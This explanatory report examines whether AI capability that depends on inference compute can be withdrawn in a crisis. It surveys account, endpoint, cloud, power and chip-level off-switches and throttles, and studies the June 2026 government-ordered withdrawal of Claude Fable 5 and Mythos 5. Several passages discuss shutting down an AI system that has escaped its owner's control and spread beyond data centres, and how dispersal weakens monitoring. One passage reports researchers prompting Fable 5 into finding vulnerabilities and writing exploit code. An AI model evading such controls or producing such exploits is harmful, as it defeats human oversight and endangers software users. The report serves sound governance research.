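# Can AI capability that depends on serving-time compute be withdrawn in a crisis?

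## What serving-time compute buys, and why it is thought to be revocable

A large AI model uses computing power, or compute, in two ways. Its developer uses a great deal once to produce the model, and whoever runs the model then uses a little more for every question it answers. For years, the compute used to produce a model largely determined how capable it was. That began to change in late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model whose scores rose with the amount of compute it used on each problem. Capability gained this way lasts only while chips are running, so it looks like something a company or a government could reduce or switch off in an emergency, unlike a model file that thousands of people have already copied. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 provided a real case to examine.

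### Weights, training compute and serving-time compute

Training produces a set of numbers called weights. The developer adjusts them over trillions of words of text until the model predicts each next word well, then adjusts them further (a stage called post-training) so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. The compute used in both stages is the model's training compute. The finished weights are an ordinary file. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the leading downloadable models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If the developer publishes the file, the model is called open-weight. If the developer keeps the file and answers customers' requests over a network, the model is called closed.

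Running the finished weights takes serving-time compute, which much of the literature calls inference compute. The hardware for a single copy is modest: Barnett's figures are 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips (GPUs) to train a frontier model and only a few to run it. What adds up is the number of requests and the length of the work on each. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, writes the lifetime total, constant factors aside, as

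C ≈ N × D + P + d × N × I

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, P the compute for post-training, d the number of requests the model serves over its lifetime, and I the number of tokens it generates for each request. Ord's rough values for a model of GPT-4's generation are a trillion weights, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. With those values, serving uses more compute than the main training run after ten billion requests, and he believes commercial frontier systems usually serve that many.

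Multiplying the length of the answer, I, by ten for one request barely changes the total in this sum. But if a system already spends most of its compute on serving, doing so for every request raises the total nearly tenfold for as long as people use the system. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord compared the difference between scaling training and scaling inference to that between a stock and a flow.

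### How to spend more on one task

The simplest way to use more serving-time compute is to let the model write more before it answers. This intermediate text is called a reasoning trace, and users often don't see it. Ord compares this to giving an employee 100 or 1,000 minutes to write a report instead of ten, with time for second drafts. Longer traces help only if the developer has first trained the model to stay coherent, by rewarding traces that end in correct answers. Otherwise the model drifts off the point. Traces can also be excessively long. On one puzzle that Ord says his ten-year-old could solve in a couple of minutes, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 wrote as much text as the whole Encyclopaedia Britannica.

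Another approach is to run the same request many times and keep the best result. An operator can use automatic tests to choose between programs, or another run of the model to choose between essays. The attempts do not depend on one another, so the operator can spread them across several data centres, which makes them harder to stop.

Search is more selective. The system explores a branching tree of possible next steps and uses the model's own estimates to choose which branches to explore further. The clearest example comes from games. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero called its neural network thousands of times during a search, which raised the finished network's playing strength rating from 3,055 to 5,185.

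Agents are models that run in a loop with tools, a memory and access to outside resources. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, holds that an agent's capability lies as much in this surrounding software as in the model. One agent can also delegate part of a task to another, so a single task may keep many copies running for hours.

*The Inference Gap* says that the same weights give qualitatively different outputs at different inference budgets (the compute allowed for one task). Ord summarises earlier work as showing that ten times more inference helps about as much as three to ten times more pre-training, though the gains often level off after a few further factors of ten. Extra inference helps most where someone can check the answer objectively, or where a person would need a long time to work it out. A user can therefore devote a thousand times the usual compute to a hard piece of mathematics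 and nothing extra to a question that needs only a quick reply.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) used public benchmark runs to test how serving-time compute trades against training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed about 1.6 million tokens, while models with ten times the training needed 111,000. That is a difference of about fourteen times, although the paper's summary gives it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about twenty-five times. Returns to serving-time compute diminished in every period studied. The data exclude methods that make repeated attempts and select among them, so they may understate what someone willing to spend heavily could achieve.

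### Ord's argument about weights and compute

Ord considers a scenario in which training compute for the leading models levels off while the compute used on each task grows a hundredfold. A thief who copied the weights would save the cost of training but would still have to find chips to run the model, and at any serious scale the chips would be the larger expense. Someone who legally downloaded an open-weight model would be in the same position, which Ord described on the podcast as "bring your own compute". Access to compute would therefore become more important relative to possession of the weights.

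Ord published two versions of this argument. The February version, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), stated without qualification that scaling inference at deployment would reduce the value of securing weights, and reduce both the benefits and the risks of open-weight models. In the October version, Ord qualified each of these effects with "somewhat" and added an exception. Someone who wants only a handful of answers, such as information towards a chemical or biological weapon, doesn't need to run the model at scale, and for that person inference scaling increases the number of models that are good enough. With Ord's rough values in the formula above, a single answer a million times longer than usual takes one ten-thousandth of the compute used in the main training run.

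All of this concerns compute used at deployment, when a model is working for a user. Ord treats compute used during training separately. A developer can run an expensive, slow version of a model to produce very good answers, then train new weights to give those answers quickly. The developer pays for that inference once, regardless of how many people later use the model, and the weights retain the benefit. To the extent that developers work this way, possessing the weights matters as much as it did before. Ord expects developers to use inference compute both in training and at deployment.

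The argument depends on where the gains are going, which outsiders have trouble seeing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the patterns monitors use to tell training from inference may converge. Ruiloba Portilla's data provide some evidence against Ord's scenario. Newer models score higher than older ones on the same number of tokens, which one would not expect if improvement in the weights had stalled.

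### Who says that serving can be revoked

Ord does not claim in either version that a government could shut serving off in a crisis, and some of what he writes suggests otherwise. He expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls to become less effective, because inference spreads across sites more easily than training does and more firms can provide it. On the podcast, he allowed that authorities might still have some control if they knew where the GPUs were and made cloud companies identify their customers.

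In *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, a post written soon after OpenAI announced o3, the policy writer Anton Leicht comes closest to saying outright that capability dependent on serving-time compute can be withdrawn. He reasons that every top-tier output has to pass through a big cluster of chips, so whoever locks down the clusters also locks down the outputs. He adds that a state can tolerate depending on an import it can stockpile, but with inference scaling "there are no strategic intelligence reserves".

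Leicht meant the point about clusters as a warning about surveillance, and he thought such control was unlikely to last because costs would fall and users would get around it. He still treats suppliers as able to withhold access. In June 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that countries should build data centres for the leading developers and ask for guaranteed access to frontier models in return.

A more familiar argument for revocability rests on the developer hosting the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that a developer hosting its own model can limit the rate of use, revoke a customer's access or discontinue the model. It loses these powers over any copy that someone downloads. This is a case for keeping weights closed, however little compute the model needs to answer. The argument from serving-time compute is more ambitious because it also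 covers actors who hold the weights, who would lose some capability if their chips stopped running. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), heavy demand for inference may push users towards cloud companies, which can check who they are, but distillation lets users move back to their own hardware. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another model, or on its own outputs when run with more compute.

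### The claim in four premises

Spelled out, the claim that a capability is revocable because it depends on serving-time compute requires all of the following.

1. The capability needs continuing compute.
2. Someone can stop that compute.
3. Nothing equivalent survives the stop.
4. It cannot soon be rebuilt elsewhere.

Leicht more or less asserts that the capability needs compute, that the compute can be cut off, and that there are no reserves, but still expects the capability to spread.

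The need for continuing compute is a matter of degree. An actor who holds the weights and has a few chips can still run the model on a small inference budget. A cut in compute would take away only the capability that a larger budget adds, which may be substantial for a long proof and close to nothing for a routine email.

Whether anyone can stop the compute depends on who is running it. Ansari reviewed twenty ways of governing inference, including quotas on each customer's use, which he describes as a means of throttling capability. A provider can shrink a customer's inference budget by lowering the quota, with no new equipment. He found none of the twenty adequate against a state that runs the service itself. Barnett thinks restraining inference is much harder than restraining training, because a frontier model runs on so few chips and no one knows how to verify that every copy of the weights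 is gone. But he concedes that if dangerous performance takes very large amounts of inference, it may be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring under the agreement he has in mind.

That concession is probably the best support for the revocability claim, because it separates being able to run a model at all from being able to run it with enough compute to make it dangerous. Ord's exception weakens that support, since an actor with one important question and a small cluster can sometimes do in weeks what a large cluster does in hours.

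Leicht's remark about reserves holds for the running model but not for its products. A proof, program or design that the model has already produced works just as well after the model stops, and distilled weights survive too. Even an actor left with nothing on the day of the cutoff may later rebuild the capability by finding another supplier, buying chips or waiting for a cheaper model.

### Three things "withdraw" can mean

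Suppose a government ministry has spent a year paying for a closed model, with very large inference budgets, to look for flaws in other countries' software. If the developer then cuts off access, the ministry can't start new searches, so in one sense the developer has withdrawn the capability. New use can be ended this way whenever the work depends on continuing compute that somebody can cut off.

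The ministry still has its list of flaws, the attack programs that the model wrote, and perhaps a small model that its engineers trained on a year of answers. Its remaining capability, meaning what it can still do after the cutoff, is well above what it had before it became a customer. Withdrawal in the sense of returning the ministry to that earlier level would require that nothing equivalent to these survived, but stopping the developer's chips leaves the ministry's own files intact. Keeping the ministry at that level is harder still, because the effort has to continue for months or years and other suppliers can restore the capability. When a company announces that it has withdrawn a model, this normally establishes only that new use has ended.

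This difference affects what an international limit on compute should count. The agreement proposed by Barnett's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations but let people keep running existing models, and Ansari found no obligation tied to inference in any of the EU, US or UK threshold schemes he examined. If stopping inference can return a dangerous actor to its earlier level, a treaty that covers only training lacks a useful emergency power. If it can only end new use, limits on inference mostly delay the danger, and there is more reason to follow Barnett's recommendation and prevent the dangerous model from being trained at all.

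## How serving could be stopped or slowed, from user accounts to chips

A capability that depends on running chips can be withdrawn only if someone can stop or slow those chips, or at least block a particular user's access to them. This could be done at five places: the user's account, the model's endpoint (the network address where customers' software sends requests), the cloud company that rents out the chips, the data centre's power and network connections, and the chip itself. A provider can cut one customer's limits today, but most chip-level controls exist only as designs or simulations.

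These controls produce two kinds of cutoff. An access cutoff stops some or all users from reaching a model but leaves the weights and chips in place, so the developer can still use the model and the chips can be used for other customers' work. A compute cutoff stops the chips from running AI work, so it also affects the developer and anyone else who holds the weights. Both access and compute can also be throttled, which reduces serving-time compute without ending it. An access cutoff may be enough if the danger comes from a customer, but a compute cutoff is needed if it comes from the operator or from a model acting on its own inside the operator's data centre.

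### The user's account

The four large providers that Ansari surveyed (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) all cap how much each customer can use per minute. In May 2026, Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its highest numbered tier allowed 4,000 requests and up to ten million input tokens. Moving a customer from the highest numbered tier to the lowest would cut its request limit by a factor of 80. Requests over the limit return an error.

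Providers could also act more precisely by capping the length of reasoning traces and leaving short answers alone. They already count reasoning tokens separately from answer tokens, and Google lets customers choose among four levels of "thinking". Such a cap is about as close as anyone can get today to removing only the capability that serving-time compute adds.

Under its published policy, Anthropic responds to serious misuse by throttling, then suspending, then terminating the account. Providers can also limit service by country or region. However, the records they offer show where a request entered the system and was routed, which may differ from the location of the chips that handled it.

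An account-level cutoff is the most selective option, since every other customer keeps the same model, but it depends on knowing who the customer is. Ansari judged thirteen of his twenty controls adequate against a casual misuser, six against a moderately capable one and three against a state-level one. The controls are therefore weakest against users such as foreign intelligence services, which a government would want to cut off in a crisis.

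### The model endpoint

A developer can also close a model to everyone. Providers routinely do this when they retire old versions, normally with notice. OpenAI, for example, emails its customers and publishes the date. In an emergency, the developer could skip the notice. The next section examines the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, when a developer cut off access.

One model often has several endpoints. Customers can reach Anthropic's Claude models through Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, so a full withdrawal has to cover all three. Google has a specific procedure for revoking access to Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and Claude Opus from version 4.7 onwards. Ansari's complete off-switch includes slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a version and, in a catastrophe, shutting down the whole platform. He found that all four providers had parts of it.

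Closing an endpoint is less selective than closing an account because it cuts off everyone who uses it, including hospitals and hobbyists, along with the suspected attacker. Other models keep running, including weaker ones from the same developer. So do copies of the closed model that have been downloaded or stolen, or that the developer uses internally. An outside government may not be able to tell whether the internal copies have stopped.

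### The cloud provider

Many organisations run models on rented chips. The cloud company can suspend a customer's account or reduce the number of chips the customer may use, without interrupting other customers' work. This cuts off or limits the customer's compute even if they hold the weights, whether open or stolen. Cloud companies already take these steps routinely, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as deployable now.

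It is hard to know which customers to cut off. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer rents, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them, but it generally can't tell what the customer is computing without looking at their code or data. Classifiers using these outside signals have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, although nobody had systematically tested them on customers who were trying to hide what they were doing. Serving is harder to judge because a model looking for software flaws and a model translating manuals do much the same arithmetic, so even a perfect detector of AI serving wouldn't show which customer was dangerous.

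Identity checks help to stop or slow serving, but Ansari points out that they were designed for a few customers who commit to long training jobs, whereas serving involves huge numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs. A customer turned away by one company can also go to another, possibly in another country, and an organisation that owns its chips doesn't need a cloud account.

### Data centre power and network

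Cutting the power to a data centre stops everything running there. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) discuss emergency shutdown in an appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. Their two examples are a data centre running an AI system that has escaped its owner's control and one that a malicious actor is using for a large cyberattack. They consider shutdown relatively straightforward technically as long as the system is confined to data centres.

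Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe two ways to cut power to AI chips. The operator can disconnect the whole building from its main and backup supplies, which outsiders can verify without going in by checking the building's power draw and perhaps thermal images. This also stops any other computing in the building, so they advise against housing important non-AI systems alongside AI chips. Alternatively, the operator can unplug only the AI servers, and inspectors or cameras can confirm this. AI chips need special racks, cooling and networking, so seeing them piled on a table is good evidence that they are not in use.

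A willing operator could probably do either within minutes or hours. If the operator refuses, a government has to find the building and then take control of it or its electricity supply. Neither method destroys anything, so the weights remain on the storage drives and service can resume when the power returns.

Cutting a data center's network connection immediately ends outside customers' access and stops a misbehaving model from reaching computers elsewhere, but the chips inside keep running their current jobs. An operator with a long search already under way could let it finish.

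In the appendix, Barnett and colleagues are much less confident about stopping AI systems that have spread beyond data centres. Authorities would first have to trace the machines, for example by their internet addresses, and the paper's authors warn that this could be effectively impossible. To slow the spread, they suggest stricter identity checks at services the systems would need, including cloud computing, online finance and freelance work platforms. They are unsure that any shutdown would be feasible if many copies were running on personal computers. For further research, they list electromagnetic pulse weapons, pervasive cyber weapons and shutting down parts of the electrical grid. All three would do serious damage to things other than AI.

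*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how far AI would have to spread before an off-switch became infeasible. The answer probably depends on how much compute the dangerous use needs.

### Locating and metering chips

In principle, controls built into a chip could work wherever the chip is and whoever owns it. None of the proposals below gives a government that power over the chips now in use, though some could work on existing hardware with new firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip).

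Location tracking relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with its own secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. If the reply takes ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels about 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go both ways. Measurements from several servers narrow the location down to a region, though not to a building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than a million dollars over several years.

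Assessments of how ready hardware-based location tracking is vary widely. Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as high and allow two to four years, while Barnett and colleagues, including Scher, give it their lowest readiness grade, which is for measures without working prototypes. Measuring a delay is easy, so the disagreement is probably about whether the secret key would be safe from an owner with physical access to the chip. Location tracking doesn't stop anything by itself, but inspectors can use it to decide where to go, and a regulator can use it as grounds to refuse a licence.

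Metering means counting the work a chip does. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters for operations, memory access and data traffic, but Nvidia built them for debugging and software can access them. FlexHEG, a more secure design that has not yet been built, would seal the chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. A meter measures only the amount of work, so it could show that a data centre had done ten times its usual amount but not what the work was for.

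### Licences that expire unless renewed

A metered chip can require a licence, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of work. When the chip has done that work, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains a new licence.

The most detailed design, in Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), places thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or data routing.

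1. A block generates a long random number, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever authorises use.
2. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block disables the function it controls and the chip's calculations fail.

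Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion. There would be so many because anyone trying to unlock the chip would then have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

The authoriser cuts off a chip by withholding its next licence. Petrie argues that the chip has to stop by default, because no "off" signal could reliably reach a chip in an unknown location with no internet connection. This makes the cutoff slower, since the authorities have to wait for the current licence to run out. Petrie suggests that licences last for some days, so that a broken communication link doesn't halt legitimate users. Shorter licences would give a faster cutoff but make accidental shutdowns more likely. Scher and Thiergart note that a licence can also expire by clock time, which would at least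 give the authorities a known deadline.

A licensing system could limit a chip's use without stopping it. An authoriser could grant a tenth of the usual allowance, or a chip without a valid licence could slow down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. A job that usually takes an hour would then take a little over four days. That delay would ruin a commercial service, but someone who needed only one answer could wait.

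Petrie leaves open who would hold the keys and mentions national regulators or a group of countries acting together. Spreading the signing power among several parties protects against theft or abuse by one of them, but those parties must then keep agreeing to issue licences. If someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would be permanently useless.

Firmware licences could be ready much sooner than licences built into new circuits, but they would be weaker. Petrie's earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), estimated that some existing chips could support licences within a year. Scher and Thiergart allow one to three years, and think a firmware licence alone would be very unlikely to hold against a state, although security cameras and inspectors could make up for some of the weakness. For on-chip controls, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*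 cites one estimate of 18 months to four years of development, followed by four years before enough chips in use have them.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a Compute Pause Button, which combines licences with several other measures to prevent training runs above a set size. Not all of these measures would carry over to serving. A cap on the total operations in one training run has no obvious equivalent when the work consists of millions of separate requests. A limit on fast connections between chips would barely affect serving, as the section on dispersal explains below. Licences carry over well, because an unlicensed chip can neither train nor serve. Model locking, in which chips encrypt the weights during training and only approved chips can decrypt and run them, might also carry over. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge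 that it does not stop misuse by the developer that trained the model.

### Hardware that slows AI work gradually

A full shutdown is hard to justify when nobody is sure how serious the threat is. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose circuits that would slow AI work by degrees while leaving most other work on the same chip alone. They worry mainly about a model that has gained control of the software around it, so they put the throttle controls where no software can reach them.

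All four of Ma and Forzani's controls restrict the chip's memory system. AI chips spend much of their time moving data, and they rely on small, fast memories to keep their processing cores supplied. These include a cache that all the cores share and "shared memory" inside each core. How much a restriction slows the model depends on what the model is doing. It first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces its answer one token at a time (decode). Ma and Forzani simulated an Nvidia A100 and tightened each control to one-eighth of the normal resource or eight times the normal delay.

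| Control | How it works | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | New data can enter only part of the cache, so the chip fetches more from slower memory | 80% | 3% |
| Cache delay | Each request to the cache waits for a set time | 3% | 80% |
| Cache response rate | The cache sends replies less often | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory access | Cores can use fewer sections of their shared memory at once | 63% | 17% |

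An 80% loss of speed makes the work take five times as long. Prefill reuses the same data many times, so it slows down when the cache shrinks. Decode does little calculation between memory requests, so added cache delay leaves the chip idle. A long reasoning trace is nearly all decode, so cache delay is the control that most directly affects serving-time compute. When a chip processes very large batches of requests together, decode begins to behave more like prefill, and the other three controls become more effective than cache delay.

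The effect is almost immediate. It settled about 5,000 clock cycles after shared memory was restricted, and about 80,000 after the cache was shrunk. At the A100's clock speed, even the longer delay is under a tenth of a millisecond (the paper gives roughly 50 milliseconds, apparently a unit error). Checking that an order to slow down was genuine would probably take longer than carrying it out.

Ma and Forzani also ran six ordinary programs from scientific computing, graphics and file conversion. The memory controls slowed these much less than they slowed the AI work, though one physics simulation was also sensitive to the restriction on shared memory. Switching off processing cores, the more obvious approach, slowed nearly everything. The memory controls add very little circuitry, as even the largest of the four needs only about 10,000 flip-flops, which each store one bit.

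This is good evidence that gradual throttling is technically possible, but nobody has built such a chip, and the results come from simulations of an Nvidia chip introduced in 2020. The circuits have to be built into a chip when it is made, so they couldn't slow the chips already in data centres. Ma and Forzani measured speed, and a slower model is less capable only if time matters. An operator can still get the same answer by waiting five times as long or using five times as many chips. Slowing a model down is most useful against something fast, such as an automated cyberattack, where it gives defenders time to investigate.

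### Why serving is harder to find and stop than training

A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months to work on one set of weights. The chips constantly exchange updates, so they need very fast connections and have usually sat in one place. If the run loses a large part of its cluster, it may have to stop. Serving is easier to divide. Each copy of a model runs on a small group of closely connected chips, and different copies can answer different requests without communicating. An operator can therefore spread the copies over many ordinary data centres, and if one of twenty equally sized sites loses power, the operator still has 95% of its capacity.

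Serving also leaves less time to react than training does. A dangerous use of a served model may be over in an afternoon, while inspectors who miss a training run in its first week will have other chances to find it.

This is why Ord expects customer checks and data-centre monitoring to weaken. Governments have been able to follow frontier AI partly by watching the largest facilities, and inference scaling reduces the need for such facilities. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide draw more than ten megawatts. Inspectors concerned with serving would have to consider all of these and many smaller sites, whereas those concerned only with frontier training could concentrate on the biggest.

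A limit on the rate of serving has the same problem. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) outlines one of the few proposals that would cap serving as well as training, at 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 can perform at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the cap corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, which would draw around 130 megawatts. The cap would therefore restrain only the very largest operators.

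Ansari partly answers Ord by pointing out that serving the largest models has historically also needed tightly connected clusters, which are detectable. He says this is changing because many new models use only part of their network for each token, which reduces the traffic between chips, and some services already split a single request among machines in different places. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer has no provider who could monitor the work. Training is becoming easier to disperse too. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work from Google DeepMind that cut the connection speed needed for large-scale training by a factor of about a hundred with similar results. The gap between training and serving is therefore narrowing, but in a way that also makes training harder to monitor.

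Ord's own arithmetic supports a stronger reply. If each task takes a hundred times more compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many tasks. Spreading the work across sites doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, and somebody has to buy, house and power them. A large operation that relies on heavy serving-time compute therefore still shows up in total chip sales and electricity use, even when no single site stands out. This doesn't help against Ord's exception, the actor who wants only a few answers and can get them from a small cluster.

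Dispersal also matters much less for an access cutoff. A developer that keeps its weights private controls every endpoint, or has contracts with the companies that do, so it can disable an account without knowing which data centre would have handled the next request. It is harder for authorities to stop someone who has the weights and their own chips. Against a state with both, only three of Ansari's controls, including rate limits, are even partly effective. Outsiders are left with the power supply, which they may be unable to reach, and chip controls that manufacturers have not yet built in.

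| Point of control | Who can act | How fast | How selective | What keeps running | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Model provider | Almost at once | One customer, region or level of reasoning | The model, for everyone else | In use |
| Model endpoint | Developer, and any cloud company that also offers the model | Almost at once for each endpoint | One model, usually for all its users | Other models, the developer's internal use and downloaded copies | In use |
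| Cloud provider | Company that rents out the chips | Quickly, once it has identified the customer | One customer, but rarely one kind of work | Other customers, other clouds and privately owned chips | In use, but identity checks are patchy |
| Data centre power and network | Operator, or a government that can reach the site or its supply | Minutes to hours with cooperation, much longer without | A building, or only its AI servers | Other sites; if only the network is cut, the chips inside as well | Possible now |
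| Chip | Holder of the licence keys, or whoever can trigger the throttle | Up to several days for a licence to expire; under a second for throttling | One chip or group of chips; throttling spares most non-AI work | Chips without the feature, which today means nearly all of them | Proposed; firmware licences are the nearest to use |

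## The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models for all users worldwide, on a few hours' notice, because of a government order. It had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Both models went offline on the evening of Friday, June 12, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

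### The order and the ninety-minute deadline

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon told Anthropic, and then, according to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that other companies' leading models worried him too.

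The administration and Anthropic's side disagree about what happened next. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A senior White House official quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) calls the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic's side says the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

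Reports differ on when the ninety minutes began. The Decoder counts them from the written order, which arrived more than four hours after the call. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) follows Axios in saying that Anthropic had ninety minutes to withdraw the models before the government imposed controls. Axios' version is more likely, since it comes from a source at Anthropic who gave the hour of the call. If the ninety minutes had begun with the written order, Anthropic would have missed the deadline by about two hours. Anthropic seems to have let an informal deadline pass and then complied with a formal order.

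That order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg saw a copy and quoted its main requirement in a report that News Times republished as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic needed a licence before sending either model abroad or giving access to any foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

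### How the shutdown spread

Anthropic posted its suspension notice at 8:50 p.m., about three and a half hours after the letter, according to the copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Axios reported that users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. A cooperative company can therefore withdraw a closed model worldwide in an evening. The engineering may have taken less time, because Anthropic was also talking to officials that day.

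Anthropic also had to cut off access to the models through other companies' services. At 9:26 p.m. Amazon notified its cloud customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions" (Pingoru, *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). GitHub, which offers Claude inside its Copilot programming assistant, suspended Fable 5 the same day (GitHub, 2026). At 4:25 the next morning the web-hosting company Netlify reported that requests to Fable 5 through its service were failing (Pingoru, *Netlify incident*, 2026). A cutoff works without any action by a reseller like Netlify, because the reseller's requests fail once the model is unavailable.

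Sessions already running also began to fail, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026). Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026) reports that programs that called Fable 5 directly received errors, while Anthropic's own apps switched to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A customer whose long job failed partway would still have had any files the job had saved, and could have given them to another model.

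### Why Americans lost access as well

Although Lutnick's order did not bar American users in the United States, Anthropic cut them off because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It could block connections from abroad, and Axios notes that it was already keeping foreign adversaries out. But a location check can't distinguish an American engineer in Seattle from an Indian engineer there on a temporary visa.

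Many requests also come from software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, points out that a sales platform or coding tool may send requests on behalf of foreign employees who never log in to Claude themselves. To sort users, Anthropic would have had to learn the nationality of everyone whose requests came through a customer's software, and it could have faced criminal penalties for mistakes.

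### What the order left in place

The withdrawal cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic kept the weights and the chips, and all its other models kept running. The reported terms did not stop its American employees from using the two models internally.

The case is only weak evidence about capability that depends on serving-time compute. Anthropic could withdraw the models because it had kept their weights private, so the case fits Toh and Jain's argument for closed weights better than the more ambitious claim about compute.

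Anthropic objected publicly to the written order but complied the same evening. It had much to lose by refusing, as an American company that had just filed confidentially to go public after investors valued it at more than $900 billion. A foreign intelligence service running stolen weights would have much less to lose by ignoring such an order.

### What users switched to

Scattered evidence suggests that many users moved to another Claude model, some within hours. In *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, the software company Cosmic says it disabled Fable 5 as soon as the order came and automatically moved every customer's agents to Opus 4.8, with no downtime. This is a vendor's description of its own service. Users of Anthropic's apps also got Opus 4.8 by default.

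Opus 4.8 had elevated errors for eight minutes from 10:03 p.m. on June 12, according to Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026), 73 minutes after the suspension notice. The timing was probably a coincidence rather than a sign of users rushing to the model, because the incident history kept by IsDown (2026) has six other entries for Opus 4.8 in the previous two weeks and none for the weekend that followed.

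Spending figures for July show that many companies were content with the weaker model even after Fable 5 became available again. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduces estimates from the payments company Ramp, based on the bills of 70,000 businesses. Opus 4.8 took 28% of their spending on Anthropic's models, the largest share, while Fable came third, behind Sonnet 4.6 at 8.3%. Willison thinks Fable's price put customers off. Inertia may also have played a part, since Cosmic left its customers' agents on Opus 4.8 unless someone changed them back.

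Switching to an equally strong model from another company was harder. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on June 26, but at first only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. A model withdrawn after a year would probably be missed much more. The organisations using Mythos 5 for defence may have lost more than ordinary customers did. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss had "stunted" some allies' cyber capabilities. Customers also kept the output Fable 5 had already produced, including answers that could be used to train other models (covered in a later section).

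### Did the order remove a danger?

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a copy of the letter that Reuters cited in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026). An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. The official said any model at that level should go through the administration first so that the government could strengthen its own defences.

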